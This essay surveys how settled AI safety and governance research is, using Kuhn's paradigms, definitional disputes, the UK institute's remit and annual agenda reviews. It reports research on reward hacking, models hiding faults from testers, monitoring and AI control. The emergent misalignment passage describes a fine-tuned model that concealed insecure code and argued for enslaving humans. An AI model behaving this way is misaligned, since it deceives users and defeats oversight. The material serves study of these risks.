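# How mature and settled are research agendas in AI safety and governance?

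## What it means for a research agenda to be settled

AI safety is the effort to prevent and reduce harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) uses the term broadly, to cover technical work, company processes and public standards, and treats alignment as the core of AI safety. Alignment means making an AI system's behaviour and goals match what its designers or users intend. According to *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), one of the first attempts to lay out the field of that name, AI safety researchers study how people build AI, while AI governance researchers study the institutions and contexts in which people build and use it. Not everyone draws the line there, and even the meaning of "AI safety" is disputed.

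A research agenda is settled to the extent that researchers agree on what the problems are, how to work on them and what would count as success. Researchers in AI safety and governance broadly agree on topics, but much less on methods or on what success would look like. In governance, legislators have written a few tools into law, notably ones that deal with computing power, although experts still argue over what those tools are for.

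A research agenda is a set of problems, methods and aims that guides the work of several researchers or organisations. It is settled when most of its researchers accept its problem, its methods and its measure of success. Two other frequent terms are frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and compute, which is the processing power used to train or run AI models. Engineers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetical steps such as one multiplication. Dafoe listed compute, talent, data and time as inputs to AI progress. Of these, only compute comes from chips, which are physical goods that a government can count and license.

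### The first agendas

People worried about advanced AI before there was any organised research on it. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) trace these worries to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that a superintelligent system could escape human control and destroy humanity. Roytburg and Miller credit *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues published in 2016, with turning such worries into a technical programme.

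The paper named five problems. Negative side effects occur when a system reaches its goal but damages something the goal did not mention. Reward hacking occurs when a system in training finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising a system whose work is too extensive or difficult for people to check in full. Safe exploration is the problem of how a system that learns by trial and error can try new actions without causing a disaster. Robustness to distributional shift means behaving well in situations unlike those in the training data.

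According to Roytburg and Miller, several of today's larger programmes descend from this 2016 list, including alignment, AI control (which constrains harmful behaviour) and interpretability (which explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings). The later programmes' names hardly match those on the list, and yearly reviews of the field show that the set of agendas is still changing.

Two years later, Allan Dafoe, who directed the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, set out a research agenda for governance. He described the task as devising the norms, policies and institutions that would best ensure the beneficial development and use of advanced AI. He divided it into three clusters of research, comparable to the work of building a new city. Work on the technical landscape examines which capabilities could appear, when,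 and from what inputs, much as a city's builders need to know the price and strength of steel. Work on AI politics examines how firms, governments and publics compete or cooperate, as developers, residents and businesses do over a city plan. Work on ideal governance is like drafting the master plan, which describes what people would build together if they could.

Dafoe warns in the preface that the document is "not authoritative" and is neither parsimonious nor comprehensive, and he deliberately gives no strong advice on which work should come first. He suggests that researchers weigh importance, tractability and neglect, and then, as perhaps the simplest rule, start with whichever questions interest them most. In its annual report for 2018, GovAI described the whole field as "in its infancy". The circle of researchers was also small, and Dafoe's acknowledgements include Amodei and Olah,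 who co-wrote the 2016 paper.

Both documents helped researchers by giving them common topics, which they had lacked. But a list of topics is much less than an agreed way of working on them. Philosophers of science have a well-known description of this difference.

### Science before and after a paradigm

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn used "paradigm" for a concrete scientific achievement that attracts a lasting group of researchers away from rival approaches and leaves them plenty of problems to solve. He called the subsequent detailed work of extending and refining that achievement "normal science".

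Kuhn's first example of a science without a paradigm is optics before Isaac Newton. One school held that light was particles coming off objects. Another held that it was a change in the medium between the object and the eye, and a third explained it by something the eye gave out. Each school emphasised the observations that suited its theory, and explained the rest with ad hoc additions or left them for later. No writer could take any common belief for granted, so each felt obliged to rebuild the subject from scratch, and wrote as much to answer the other schools as to explain nature. Kuhn regarded these people as scientists and credited them with much that Newton later used, but he judged the sum of their work to be something less than science.

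His second example shows how the situation ends. In the early eighteenth century there were almost as many theories of electricity as important experimenters. One group thought electricity was a fluid that runs through conductors, so several of its members tried to bottle it. The result was the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge. Benjamin Franklin's success in explaining the jar was the best argument for his theory, and some time between 1740 and 1780 it became the field's common starting point. Electricians stopped arguing about first principles, built special equipment and took on narrower, more exact problems. They increasingly wrote short articles for one another instead of books for the educated public.

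According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* entry, an accepted achievement of this kind suggests new puzzles and ways to approach them, and supplies the standard for judging proposed solutions. A field in its "pre-paradigm" period has no common source for any of these. Even within a single school, progress is slow because so much effort goes into arguing with other schools over fundamentals.

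A settled agenda can contain open problems and lively disputes, provided that the people in dispute agree on what would decide the matter, or agree that nothing would. The electrical case had an open problem and a dispute of this kind. Electricians accepted Franklin's theory even though it never quite explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. Kuhn thought this was normal, since a new paradigm is at first largely a promise of success. In 1759 Robert Symmer proposed that there were two electrical fluids instead of one, and electricians remained divided on the point for years. But they soon agreed that no experiment could tell the two versions apart, and both camps went on using the same theory.

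Kuhn's scheme fits AI safety and governance imperfectly. He drew his examples from the natural sciences, and left open which parts of social science, if any, had acquired a paradigm. He saw new journals and specialist societies as usually a sign that a scientific group had found its first paradigm, but made an exception for medicine, technology and law, which exist mainly to meet an outside social need. AI safety and governance also exist to meet an outside need, so their conferences, institutes and job titles are poor evidence that their researchers agree on anything fundamental.

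### The label "pre-paradigmatic"

Alignment researchers have applied Kuhn's term to their own field. An influential example is John Wentworth, an independent researcher on alignment and the theory of agency. His guide for newcomers, *How to Get Into Independent Research on Alignment/Agency*, cites Kuhn's passage on optics and says that it very much applies to alignment. Wentworth argues that researchers lack the right frames for thinking about the problem as well as the answers to it. They are trying to solve a problem that largely has not happened yet, on technology that nobody has invented. He concludes that finding the paradigm is a central part of the job, and that newcomers should expect to spend a great deal of time explaining their choice of problem, tools and strategy to people who think in other terms.

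Two people in a pre-paradigmatic field can agree that a piece of work is reasonable without agreeing that it is important. In the discussion beneath the guide, one researcher described comparing notes with Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who assessed grant applications. The two held very different views of what matters most in alignment and expected to rank applications quite differently, but they expected to agree on most decisions about which ones deserved any funding.

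*Pre-paradigmatic*, a short note on the research of a group called Dovetail, uses the label more narrowly. It deals with agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents, goals and optimisation are. According to the note, researchers have no generally agreed set of concepts, theories and methods, but they agree on the cluster of phenomena and problems for which they want a paradigm. This diagnosis is milder than that of Wentworth, who doubted that anyone had the right frames even for stating the problem. If the note is right, the disagreement begins later, when researchers have to turn a shared worry into exact definitions.

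Wentworth's advice to explain one's frames at length doesn't quite fit Kuhn's history. The electrical schools reached agreement because one of them explained a striking piece of apparatus better than its rivals could and the next generation followed it, not because the schools talked through their differences. On that reading, alignment needs a result that people from competing schools would all recognise as a success.

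Such a result may be unusually hard to produce in alignment research. Navaie argues that most AI research sets out to show what a system can do, whereas alignment research has to show what a system will not do, even under pressure and in untested conditions. A capable model might also behave well because it is hiding its faults from the testers, so a passed test is more ambiguous evidence than a shock from a Leyden jar. Aviation regulators work to a target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Navaie holds that no comparable number would make sense for alignment at present, because researchers have no failure statistics, no well-defined list of ways to fail, and no stable conditions under which to measure.

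### Five questions for judging an agenda

Parts of a field can mature at different speeds, and an agenda can be settled in some respects but not others. The term "pre-paradigmatic" misses these differences because it describes the field as a whole. Asking five separate questions gives a more precise picture.

1. Do researchers share a definition of the problem? The evidence would be that groups with no ties to one another describe the same problem in their own papers.
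2. Do they share methods and a measure of success? The evidence would be that rival groups run comparable tests and accept the same outcomes as good or bad news.
3. Do results build on one another? The evidence would be replications, and later studies that rely on earlier findings instead of starting afresh.
4. Do experts agree when someone asks them independently? The evidence would be surveys or ratings in which the participants cannot see or negotiate each other's answers.
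5. Have standards bodies or legislators adopted the agenda's ideas? The evidence would be the text of standards, statutes and regulations in force.

In Kuhn's account, a paradigm gives a field shared problems, methods and standards of success, and normal science steadily accumulates results. The question about independent experts matters because a small group that meets often can produce a joint statement more easily than it can reach a common judgement. The question about adoption matters because governance research is meant to lead to rules, and a theory that no institution ever uses has not fulfilled part of its purpose.

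The evidence on most of these questions is patchy. Navaie made a small start on whether results build on one another by checking ten alignment papers for signs of good research practice. Nine substantively discussed their own limitations or remaining risks, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Navaie coded the papers alone, and with so few of them, the true share citing such a check could be as high as 28 per cent. The test is also severe, since a new paper can hardly cite a replication of itself, although it could report an outside audit done before publication. The finding suggests that independent checking is uncommon in alignment research, but it does not show how often later researchers confirm or overturn published results.

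Adoption in law is the easiest of the five to observe but also the easiest to misread, because a regulator can adopt a limit long before scientists agree on the risk behind it. The regulator only needs a number that is cautious and that inspectors can measure. Many countries, for example, limit the radiation dose that a member of the public may receive from regulated activities to 1 millisievert a year. Such limits rest on the linear no-threshold model, which holds that cancer risk rises in proportion to the dose, starting from zero. Scientists cannot easily test the model at such low doses, because the few extra cancers it predicts would be hard to detect among the many that occur anyway. In the mid-2000s the French academies of sciences and of medicine argued that the model overstates the danger of low doses, while a committee of the US National Academies found the evidence consistent with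 it. The legal limits stayed in force despite this disagreement. Similarly, a legal threshold for training compute can be exact and enforceable while researchers still disagree about how closely compute corresponds to danger.

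## The dispute over what counts as AI safety

People who work on AI safety disagree about which harms the term covers, so they can hardly share a definition of the field's problem. Some apply it to any effort to reduce harm from AI, including work on discrimination by hiring software or on machine-written propaganda. Others use it mainly for preventing catastrophes that future systems could cause, such as a permanent loss of human control.

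### The broad definition and two narrower ones

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the broad use of the term. Under their definition, the Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems, regardless of the harms' size or timing. This excludes questions about who may legitimately hold power over an AI system and how AI could improve political representation, because they are not questions about harm.

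Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many safety researchers would accept this definition if asked, but often use a narrower one in practice. They support this with several quotations. A 2021 paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues defines safety research broadly, then adds an "emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". Wikipedia's article on AI safety begins with accidents and misuse, then singles out existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster. The Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss alignment, says it exists mainly because misaligned AI may be the greatest danger civilisation has ever faced. These sources are prominent, so the narrow usage is clearly influential. But nobody sampled them systematically, so they don't show how many researchers share it.

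Harding and Kirk-Giannini draw two rival definitions from this material. The Catastrophic Conception limits the field wholly or mainly to catastrophic harms from future systems. The Engineering Conception treats it as a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that identifies hazards in systems such as aircraft, estimates how likely they are and recommends ways to reduce them. Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask which definition best explains why the standard examples of safety research belong together, and which would do most to reduce harm from AI.

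They argue that both rival conceptions leave out standard examples of AI safety work. Limiting AI safety to catastrophic risk fits poorly with most technical safety research, which consists of experiments on existing models. Methods for making a model robust or interpretable have no special connection with catastrophe, and a language model's hate speech and bomb-making instructions both come from the text it learned from. The Engineering Conception excludes theoretical work on whether intelligent agents would seek power. It also excludes much of AI governance, such as proposals to license models according to the compute used to train them.

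Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare the definitions' effects on harm by imagining three research communities, each organised around one definition. The community with the broad definition backs whatever promises to reduce harm most. The other two automatically exclude some useful projects, so they probably reduce harm less. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also see a danger of gatekeeping. Two teams could run much the same experiment on a current model, but under the Catastrophic Conception only a team that linked its result to future systems would get credit for safety work. They expect that, in practice, the teams that make this link will be those that already accept the Catastrophic Conception.

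### Can a field that covers every harm set priorities?

The obvious objection is that such a broad field gives nobody any guidance. Fearnley and Habli (2025) report two versions of this objection in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*. John Tasioulas, who directed Oxford's institute for AI ethics, complained that the declaration from the British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti asked readers to imagine that the US agency responsible for preventing workplace injuries also had to prevent workplace discrimination.

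Fearnley and Habli compare the widening use of "AI safety" with the definition in safety science, where a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They argue that algorithmic bias and existential risk both go beyond that definition. This is less convincing for existential risk, because extinction is about as serious a harm to human health as there could be. Fearnley and Habli take no position on whether the widening is good overall, but they warn that if everything is a safety issue, the concept may become too broad to use.

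Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply to a related worry that catastrophic risks would lose priority in a field that covers all harms. They say a definition determines only which projects are eligible. If work on catastrophic risks reduces harm more effectively than other work, it will take priority in the broad field on its merits, though they suspect that it is not more effective.

This answers the charge that a broad definition by itself demotes catastrophic risk. It is a much weaker answer to the charge that the field could not rank its projects at all, because the community the authors imagine already knows how much harm each project would prevent. A real funder might have to choose between a study of biased hiring software, whose victims can be counted, and a study of whether a future model could escape human control, where the harm might be enormous and its probability is disputed. Health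 economists face comparisons almost as awkward, but they have a common unit, the quality-adjusted life year, which is a year of life weighted by how healthy it is, and AI safety has no equivalent. The authors give no estimate to support their suspicion about catastrophic risk, and someone with the opposite suspicion could accept their definition and fund entirely different work.

Their test also favours the broad definition from the start, because they judge each definition by how well it would reduce AI harms of every kind. A defender of the Catastrophic Conception would instead judge each by how well it would prevent catastrophe. A restricted field can also protect work that would lose an open competition, for instance because its results are slow or hard to measure.

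Narrowing the field to catastrophes wouldn't supply a common unit either, because researchers would still have to weigh engineered pandemics against loss of control. The objection therefore gives little reason to prefer the narrow definition, but it does show a limit of the broad one. "Reduce harm from AI" describes what many research agendas have in common, but it is too general to define the shared problem of any one of them. Kasirzadeh (2025) writes in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* that societies may never agree on the probability of extinction but can still agree that autonomous vehicles should obey speed limits. This more modest kind of agreement can be reached on one failure at a time, without ranking the whole field.

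### What peer-reviewed papers cover

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) had already approached the question by counting papers. They searched Web of Science and Scopus, two large indexes of mainly peer-reviewed research, for papers that combined a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word for a stage in a system's life, such as "design" or "deploy". The search closed on 1 November 2023 and found 2,666 papers. They found another 117 by tracing the citations of 11 influential papers, including the 2016 agenda *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They kept 383 papers after discarding those that were not mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motive, or applied only to one narrow use.

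They sorted these by the risk each one addressed. In descending order of frequency, the eight types were:

- noise and outliers, as when wrong labels in the training data mislead a classifier
- lack of monitoring, which includes the opacity of large neural networks
- system misspecification, or misunderstanding what a system is for
- lack of control enforcement, which includes goals that conflict with human preferences
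- unsafe exploration, which the 2016 agenda also covered
- adversarial attacks, in which someone designs inputs to make a system fail
- non-stationary distributions, meaning conditions that change over time
- undesirable behaviour, such as an agent that tampers with its own reward signal

The few papers that directly discuss extinction are in the smallest group, undesirable behaviour. That group's size understates the amount of work on alignment, because the papers on conflicting goals are classed under control enforcement. The most common method was to develop algorithms and test them on data. Simulations of learning agents and frameworks for analysis, such as benchmarks, were also common, and about a tenth of the papers offered algorithms with mathematical proofs. By Kasirzadeh's count, roughly two-thirds of the 383 papers proposed or tested a concrete way to reduce some risk.

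Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues the older work of making aircraft, medicines and power stations safe, and that people are wrong to identify it with existential risk. This result partly reflects how they selected papers. "Robust" is an everyday word in statistics, so searching for it can bring in work on training classifiers on noisy data, and some of the researchers who do that work may never have thought of themselves as working in AI safety. The review also leaves out forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and most preprints (papers posted online before peer review). Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge both gaps, but people worried about existential risk publish much of their work in these places, so leaving them out biases the result towards the review's conclusion. The search also closed less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, too early to include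 most research on the models that now dominate the field.

The review shows that there is a large scientific literature on ordinary AI failures, and that limiting the definition of AI safety to catastrophe would exclude most of it. It leaves open what most people who call their own work "AI safety" are trying to prevent.

### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller used the proceedings of twelve AI conferences from 2020 to 2025 to test whether safety and ethics researchers often write papers together, as they would if they worked in a single field. They expected a gap between the two groups. Ethics researchers object that speculation about distant disasters diverts money and attention from people whom AI is harming now, while safety researchers object that calls for justice or inclusion are often too vague for an engineer to build into a model.

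Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard irrelevant matches. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They classified papers that matched only safety keywords as pure safety (44.6 per cent), those that matched only ethics keywords as pure ethics (45.9 per cent), and the rest as mixed (9.5 per cent). They labelled authors in the same way, based on their papers. Some of the keyword choices are debatable, such as treating "interpretability" as a safety term but "transparency" and "AI governance" as ethics terms.

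Roytburg and Miller's main measure is homophily, the share of co-authorship ties that join two people from the same group. Among authors with at least two papers, it was 83.1 per cent. Two groups of similar size that mixed at random would score about 50 per cent, so the preference for one's own side is strong. However, 51 per cent of these authors were labelled mixed, and Roytburg and Miller seem either to have left them out of the calculation or to have assigned each of them to a side. The published figures (83.1 per cent overall, 73.5 for safety and 68.2 for ethics) fit together exactly if every tie counted joins safety to safety, ethics to ethics, or one to the other. If the mixed authors were left out, the headline figure omits the people most likely to work with both sides.

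Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers, and found that 58.0 per cent of these chains ran through the best-connected 1 per cent of authors. They take this as a sign that contact between the two groups depends on a few people. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9 per cent. Most of the concentration therefore comes from the few prolific authors who link the whole network, rather than from the divide between safety and ethics.

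A further test measured the share of author pairs that a chain of at most five co-authorships could connect. The share was 16.9 per cent for safety–ethics pairs, against 21.5 per cent with shuffled labels, which again points to a real separation. But it was only 15.0 per cent for pairs within ethics, against 23.6 per cent within safety. Ethics researchers are thus slightly further from one another than from safety researchers, so part of the apparent separation may just reflect loose connections within the ethics literature.

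Specialists mostly co-author with others on their own side, but about half of the repeat authors have published something that touches both subjects. Co-authorship is also a demanding test of how connected the two sides are, since researchers can read and use the work of people they never write with.

### A state institute redraws the boundary

Governments have to decide what AI safety covers when they set up an organisation to work on it, and the British government has done so twice. Its *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set four priorities for testing models: capabilities that criminals or terrorists could misuse, the strength of safeguards, loss of control, and impacts on society. The societal impacts included privacy harms, biased outputs and systemic discrimination, so the plan came close to the definition that Harding and Kirk-Giannini favour. According to We Count's *AI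 Safety Institute Approach to Evaluations*, one of the two case studies that the institute released on its early testing was also about bias.

On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The institute also gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and the creation of child sexual abuse images. Kyle said in the announcement that the institute's work "won't change".

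Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to a parliamentary committee that other programmes in the same department were dealing with bias, and that the institute would still cover dangers from the models themselves as well as misuse by people. On this account, the government had divided up the work and had not decided that bias was harmless. The fact-checking organisation Full Fact, however, objected to the narrower remit, as UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025) reported. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) criticised the turn towards defence and national security, on the ground that frontier models have security weaknesses of their own.

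The new boundary follows neither of the philosophers' main definitions. The AI Security Institute's six risk areas still include societal resilience and human influence, alongside cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse and autonomous systems. Its Societal Resilience Team is concerned with chatbots that have influenced young people towards self-harm, and with AI tools that undermine learning in schools. The remit therefore includes harms that are not catastrophic, such as poorer learning, but excludes discrimination. Politics and the division of work between government programmes seem to have shaped the boundary more than any theory of safety.

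Political pressure can also make people who worry about catastrophe want some distance from research on bias. *Alignment and Safety Part One*, a LessWrong post, argues that the Trump administration and technology companies have used the association between catastrophic risk and bias research to dismiss concerns about both extinction and unemployment.

### Funding, hiring and what gets counted

The boundary affects which research gets public money. In 2024 the institute offered grants for "systemic AI safety", and the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding* cited controlling fake images on the platforms that spread them as an example of a suitable project. In March 2025 the renamed institute opened a fund for research on preventing misuse, according to the trade association techUK (2025). In October 2026 ministers promised the institute a further £120 million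 and justified the spending by pointing to cyber, biological and other AI-enabled threats, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

Hiring changed too, though less completely. In its first months, the AI Safety Institute recruited Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, to lead its work on societal impacts. After its name changed, it advertised for specialists in criminal misuse, but it has also sought staff to study psychological wellbeing and trust in information. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would go much further in joining the two sides. They want AI companies to stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, conferences to accept work on both social and catastrophic harms, and funders to support projects that make no claim about catastrophe.

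Companies can exploit either definition when they describe their own work as safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini fear that if safety means only future catastrophes, developers can talk about it constantly while resisting effective regulation. Fearnley and Habli point to the opposite danger, that if safety is not kept distinct from other good qualities, a company can present a general improvement in its models as a safety advance. Anyone who adds up the field's papers, staff or budgets also has to choose a definition first. For example, Harding and Kirk-Giannini count a study of biased hiring software as AI safety, while Roytburg and Miller count it as ethics. Such a study has been outside the British institute's focus since February 2025.

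## Three annual reviews of technical research agendas

Every year since 2023, a small team has tried to list every active research agenda in technical AI safety. Gavin Leech, a researcher at the consultancy Arb Research, started the series with one co-author in *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* (2023). Larger teams wrote *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) and Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025). Leech recalled in the first edition that people had warned him the field was pre-paradigmatic when he entered it five years earlier. He thought they had been right, because the live agendas had since "changed completely". Readers can use the later editions to check whether that turnover has continued.

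### How the reviewers compile the lists

The reviewers include technical work meant to prevent future AI systems from having large, unintended and harmful effects. This scope is close to the Catastrophic Conception that Harding and Kirk-Giannini reject. The reviewers leave out misuse, policy, technical standards and AI rights, so their lists contain almost nothing about governance.

As the reviewers use the word, an agenda can span many papers and organisations, and one paper can belong to several agendas. Arb Research puts work in the same agenda if it has similar methods, similar aims or the same leaders. Some agendas are tightly organised, such as the AI company Anthropic's work on circuits, which traces the steps of a model's computation. In others, the researchers barely know they share an agenda. The largest of these is "iterative alignment", the reviewers' name for adjusting a model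 until its outputs look right, which most AI companies do and nobody leads. The reviewers admit that they mostly capture problems clear enough to write a paper about. This is a real gap because much of the work in a young field may still be too vague for a paper.

The way the reviewers find material has changed a great deal. In the 2023 edition, an agenda qualified if Leech had heard of it and at least one person had recently worked on it. For the 2024 edition, the reviewers searched conferences and the Alignment Forum, and described their criterion for inclusion as "vibes". For the 2025 edition, which covers the year to 30 November 2025, they searched much more widely, as they describe on their website under *Methodology*. They collected every paper on the preprint server arXiv with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, all papers by about 120 safety researchers,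 and all posts on the Alignment Forum. A language model filtered some 3,300 candidate links and assigned them to agendas, but it systematically missed things, so the reviewers went through the results by hand. They also tried to have AI build the categories from the papers, but thought the results weren't very good, so the categories reflect their own judgement. They call the review "shallow" because they are not specialists in most of it and spent only about two hours on each entry.

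Readers of the 2025 edition soon found mistakes. The entry on AE Studio, a company that looks for overlooked alignment ideas, listed three outputs with working links but made-up titles. It also cited a critique that did not exist, at a web address that looked like a language model's placeholder. A reader involved in the company's research supplied the real titles, and the reviewers corrected the entry. They had limited language models to one simple task at a time and checked the output, but evidently missed some errors. Two entries still list different authors for the same paper on inoculation prompting, which means asking a model to misbehave during training so that the bad behaviour doesn't spread.

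Earlier editions had similar problems. Leech expected the first to contain more than ten inaccurate claims, and a reader of the second pointed out that a supposed critique of one plan was actually a summary of it. Anyone who wants to know who wrote what should check the original papers, but such mistakes matter less for the broad picture of which topics people are working on.

### What changed between the editions

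| | 2023 edition | 2024 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links, by the reviewers' count | about 200 | about 300 | about 800 |
| Entries with their own summary | 55 | 61 | 74, plus company profiles |
| Main headings | understand existing models; control; make AI solve it; theory; labs | the first four, plus safety by design and miscellaneous | labs; black-box; white-box; safety by construction; make AI solve it; theory; multi-agent; evaluations |

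The number of links is a poor guide to the field's growth. In *Methodology*, the reviewers explain the increase by saying "We looked harder and the field has grown", and they estimate that the field grows by around 20 per cent a year. At that rate, the 300 links of 2024 would have become about 360, so most of the jump to 800 probably comes from looking harder. The reviewers also list some papers more than once, including an OpenAI paper on emergent misalignment that appears in four places.

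Comparing the entries is more useful, although deciding when two entries describe the same agenda takes some judgement. Of the 55 entries in 2023, 40 continued into 2024, four merged into two, and 11 no longer had their own entries. The 2024 review added 19, bringing the total to 61. One merger, which Leech had hoped for in the first edition, combined two plans for AI systems whose actions come with mathematical proofs of safety, now called "guaranteed safe AI". The other removed a duplicate, since Leech had listed activation engineering (changing a model's behaviour by altering the numbers it computes internally) under two headings.

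Seven of the 11 lost entries disappeared without comment. They were small projects, with no more than four staff wherever Leech had given an estimate. The other four were still mentioned, for example in a cross-reference or on the list of inactive work. Most of the 19 additions were single organisations, and some were already active before they were listed. For example, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, received its own entry in 2024, but Leech had mentioned its work on deception the year before.

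The 2025 edition is harder to compare, because the reviewers rebuilt it around types of solution and paid less attention to charismatic leaders. The 2024 edition's miscellaneous section had 15 entries, mostly for organisations. Twelve of these were not entries in 2025, though many of the researchers involved appear under other headings.

The reviewers also replaced the main division between "control" and "understanding" with one between "black-box" and "white-box" methods. Black-box methods work with a model's inputs and outputs, while white-box methods look inside it. Activation engineering has moved in each review. Leech put it under both understanding and control, the 2024 team put it under control, and the latest review puts it under white-box methods. The new division isn't sharp either, since the review counts a closely related technique, steering a model by changing its internal representations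 while it runs, as black-box.

Some new headings cover old work. Leech had listed the study of oddities such as glitch tokens (strings of text that make a model behave strangely) as "eliciting model anomalies", and it is now called "model psychopathology". Work on model constitutions, the written principles that companies train models to follow, has its own heading, but he had filed it under the ordinary training of models. Evaluations had grown enormously and became a main heading with 12 entries.

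Other changes were real. In 2023 Leech listed a small project at Anthropic on supervising models by reading the reasoning they write out. A year later the reviewers knew of no public output from it. By 2025 the same idea, now called chain-of-thought monitoring, had 17 outputs and an estimated 10 to 100 full-time researchers. In between, companies had begun to sell models that write out long reasoning before they answer, which gave researchers much more reasoning to study.

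Roughly 30 of the 55 entries from 2023 have a recognisable successor in 2025, allowing for new names, though a stricter reader would find fewer. That is a lot of turnover for two years, but well short of a complete change.

### Why agendas end

The reviewers keep a list of inactive work, which they call the graveyard. In the 2024 edition it included the Future of Humanity Institute, where Dafoe wrote his governance agenda, and several former teams at OpenAI. It also included the Cambridge laboratory of the researcher David Krueger, who had moved to the Mila institute in Montreal and was listed among the active entries there. These entries reflect closures, departures and a move between institutions rather than any refutation of the ideas.

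OpenAI's Superalignment project aimed to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one. In 2023, Leech put the project's resources at a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured. For this project, the 2024 graveyard listed only the team's name. A reader objected that the whole team had dissolved and its leaders had left. A reviewer replied that the work continued elsewhere, and the reader agreed that the agenda was still alive. A year later, Arb Research found no named successor at OpenAI.

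Research agendas are seldom refuted, partly because few people publish critiques of them. The reviewers found no published critique for about a third of the 2024 entries, and in 2025 they still called technical critiques "somewhat rare". In the 2023 edition, Leech complained that the field had "nearly no ratchet", meaning that it kept no common record of what people had abandoned or renamed, and why. This suggests that results may not build on one another, since a newcomer can easily repeat a failed project without knowing that anyone tried it.

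### Emergent misalignment, a new agenda

Results do sometimes build on one another quickly. In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues published *Emergent Misalignment*, for which they further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes and not mentioning them. The resulting model also misbehaved on questions unrelated to code. For example, it gave malicious advice and argued that AI should enslave humans. On a set of selected questions it gave such answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model never did. The broader misbehaviour did not appear in a control experiment where the code was just as insecure but the user had asked for it for a security class, so the deceit implied by the original examples was apparently what mattered.

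By the end of November 2025, Arb Research had listed 17 outputs on the subject and estimated that 10 to 50 people worked on it full time, with more than $1 million in funding. Researchers looked for the effect in models that reason before answering, produced it in small models that are easier to study, and tested whether training a model to cheat at harmless tasks would also cause it. Most of the 17 outputs start from Betley's result, but two or three are a loose fit. *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, for instance, is not about this kind of training.

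This effect is the closest thing in the three reviews to Kuhn's Leyden jar. It is surprising, and groups with different views, including a team at OpenAI, could reproduce it and wanted to explain it. Within months they were working on a shared problem, without having first agreed on what alignment is. The explanation is less certain, and one of the two critiques the reviewers list attributes the effect to the models' sensitivity to prompt wording. Even if researchers agreed on why one kind of training goes wrong, they would still be far from agreeing on how to test whether a model is aligned.

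### Agent foundations, an old one

Agent foundations researchers want definitions exact enough to prove results about systems more intelligent than people. Optimisation is hard to define this way. An early proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky measures it by how unlikely it is that chance would produce a result at least as good. A process that reaches a result in the best 1/1,024 of all possible results has exerted 10 bits of optimisation, because 2 to the power of 10 is 1,024. But the measure depends on how one ranks the results. If one counts lower ground as better, a river that runs down to the sea is a powerful optimiser, though hardly anyone would say it has a goal. The reviewers wrote in both 2023 and 2024 that existing theories were either rigorous or good at capturing what people mean by "optimisation", and that researchers were looking for one that was both.

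For many years the centre of this work was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000 under another name, at first to speed up the development of AI, and within a few years turned it towards the dangers. It changed its strategy several more times:

- In 2014 its researchers published a technical agenda on the mathematical foundations of agents.
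- From 2017 it also pursued newer, more practical lines of research, and in 2018 it announced that it would keep most results private by default.
- At the end of 2020 its leaders said that the newer research had largely failed.
- In January 2024 they put policy and public communication ahead of research.

*Technical AI Safety Research*, an online overview of the field, quotes MIRI's judgement in 2024 that research was "extremely unlikely to succeed in time" without action by governments. So MIRI made its last change mainly because its leaders thought the research would take too long, not because they had concluded that the definitions were unnecessary or that someone else had found them. The 2024 edition described MIRI as a policy organisation and listed its agent foundations team in the graveyard, noting that some members were continuing elsewhere.

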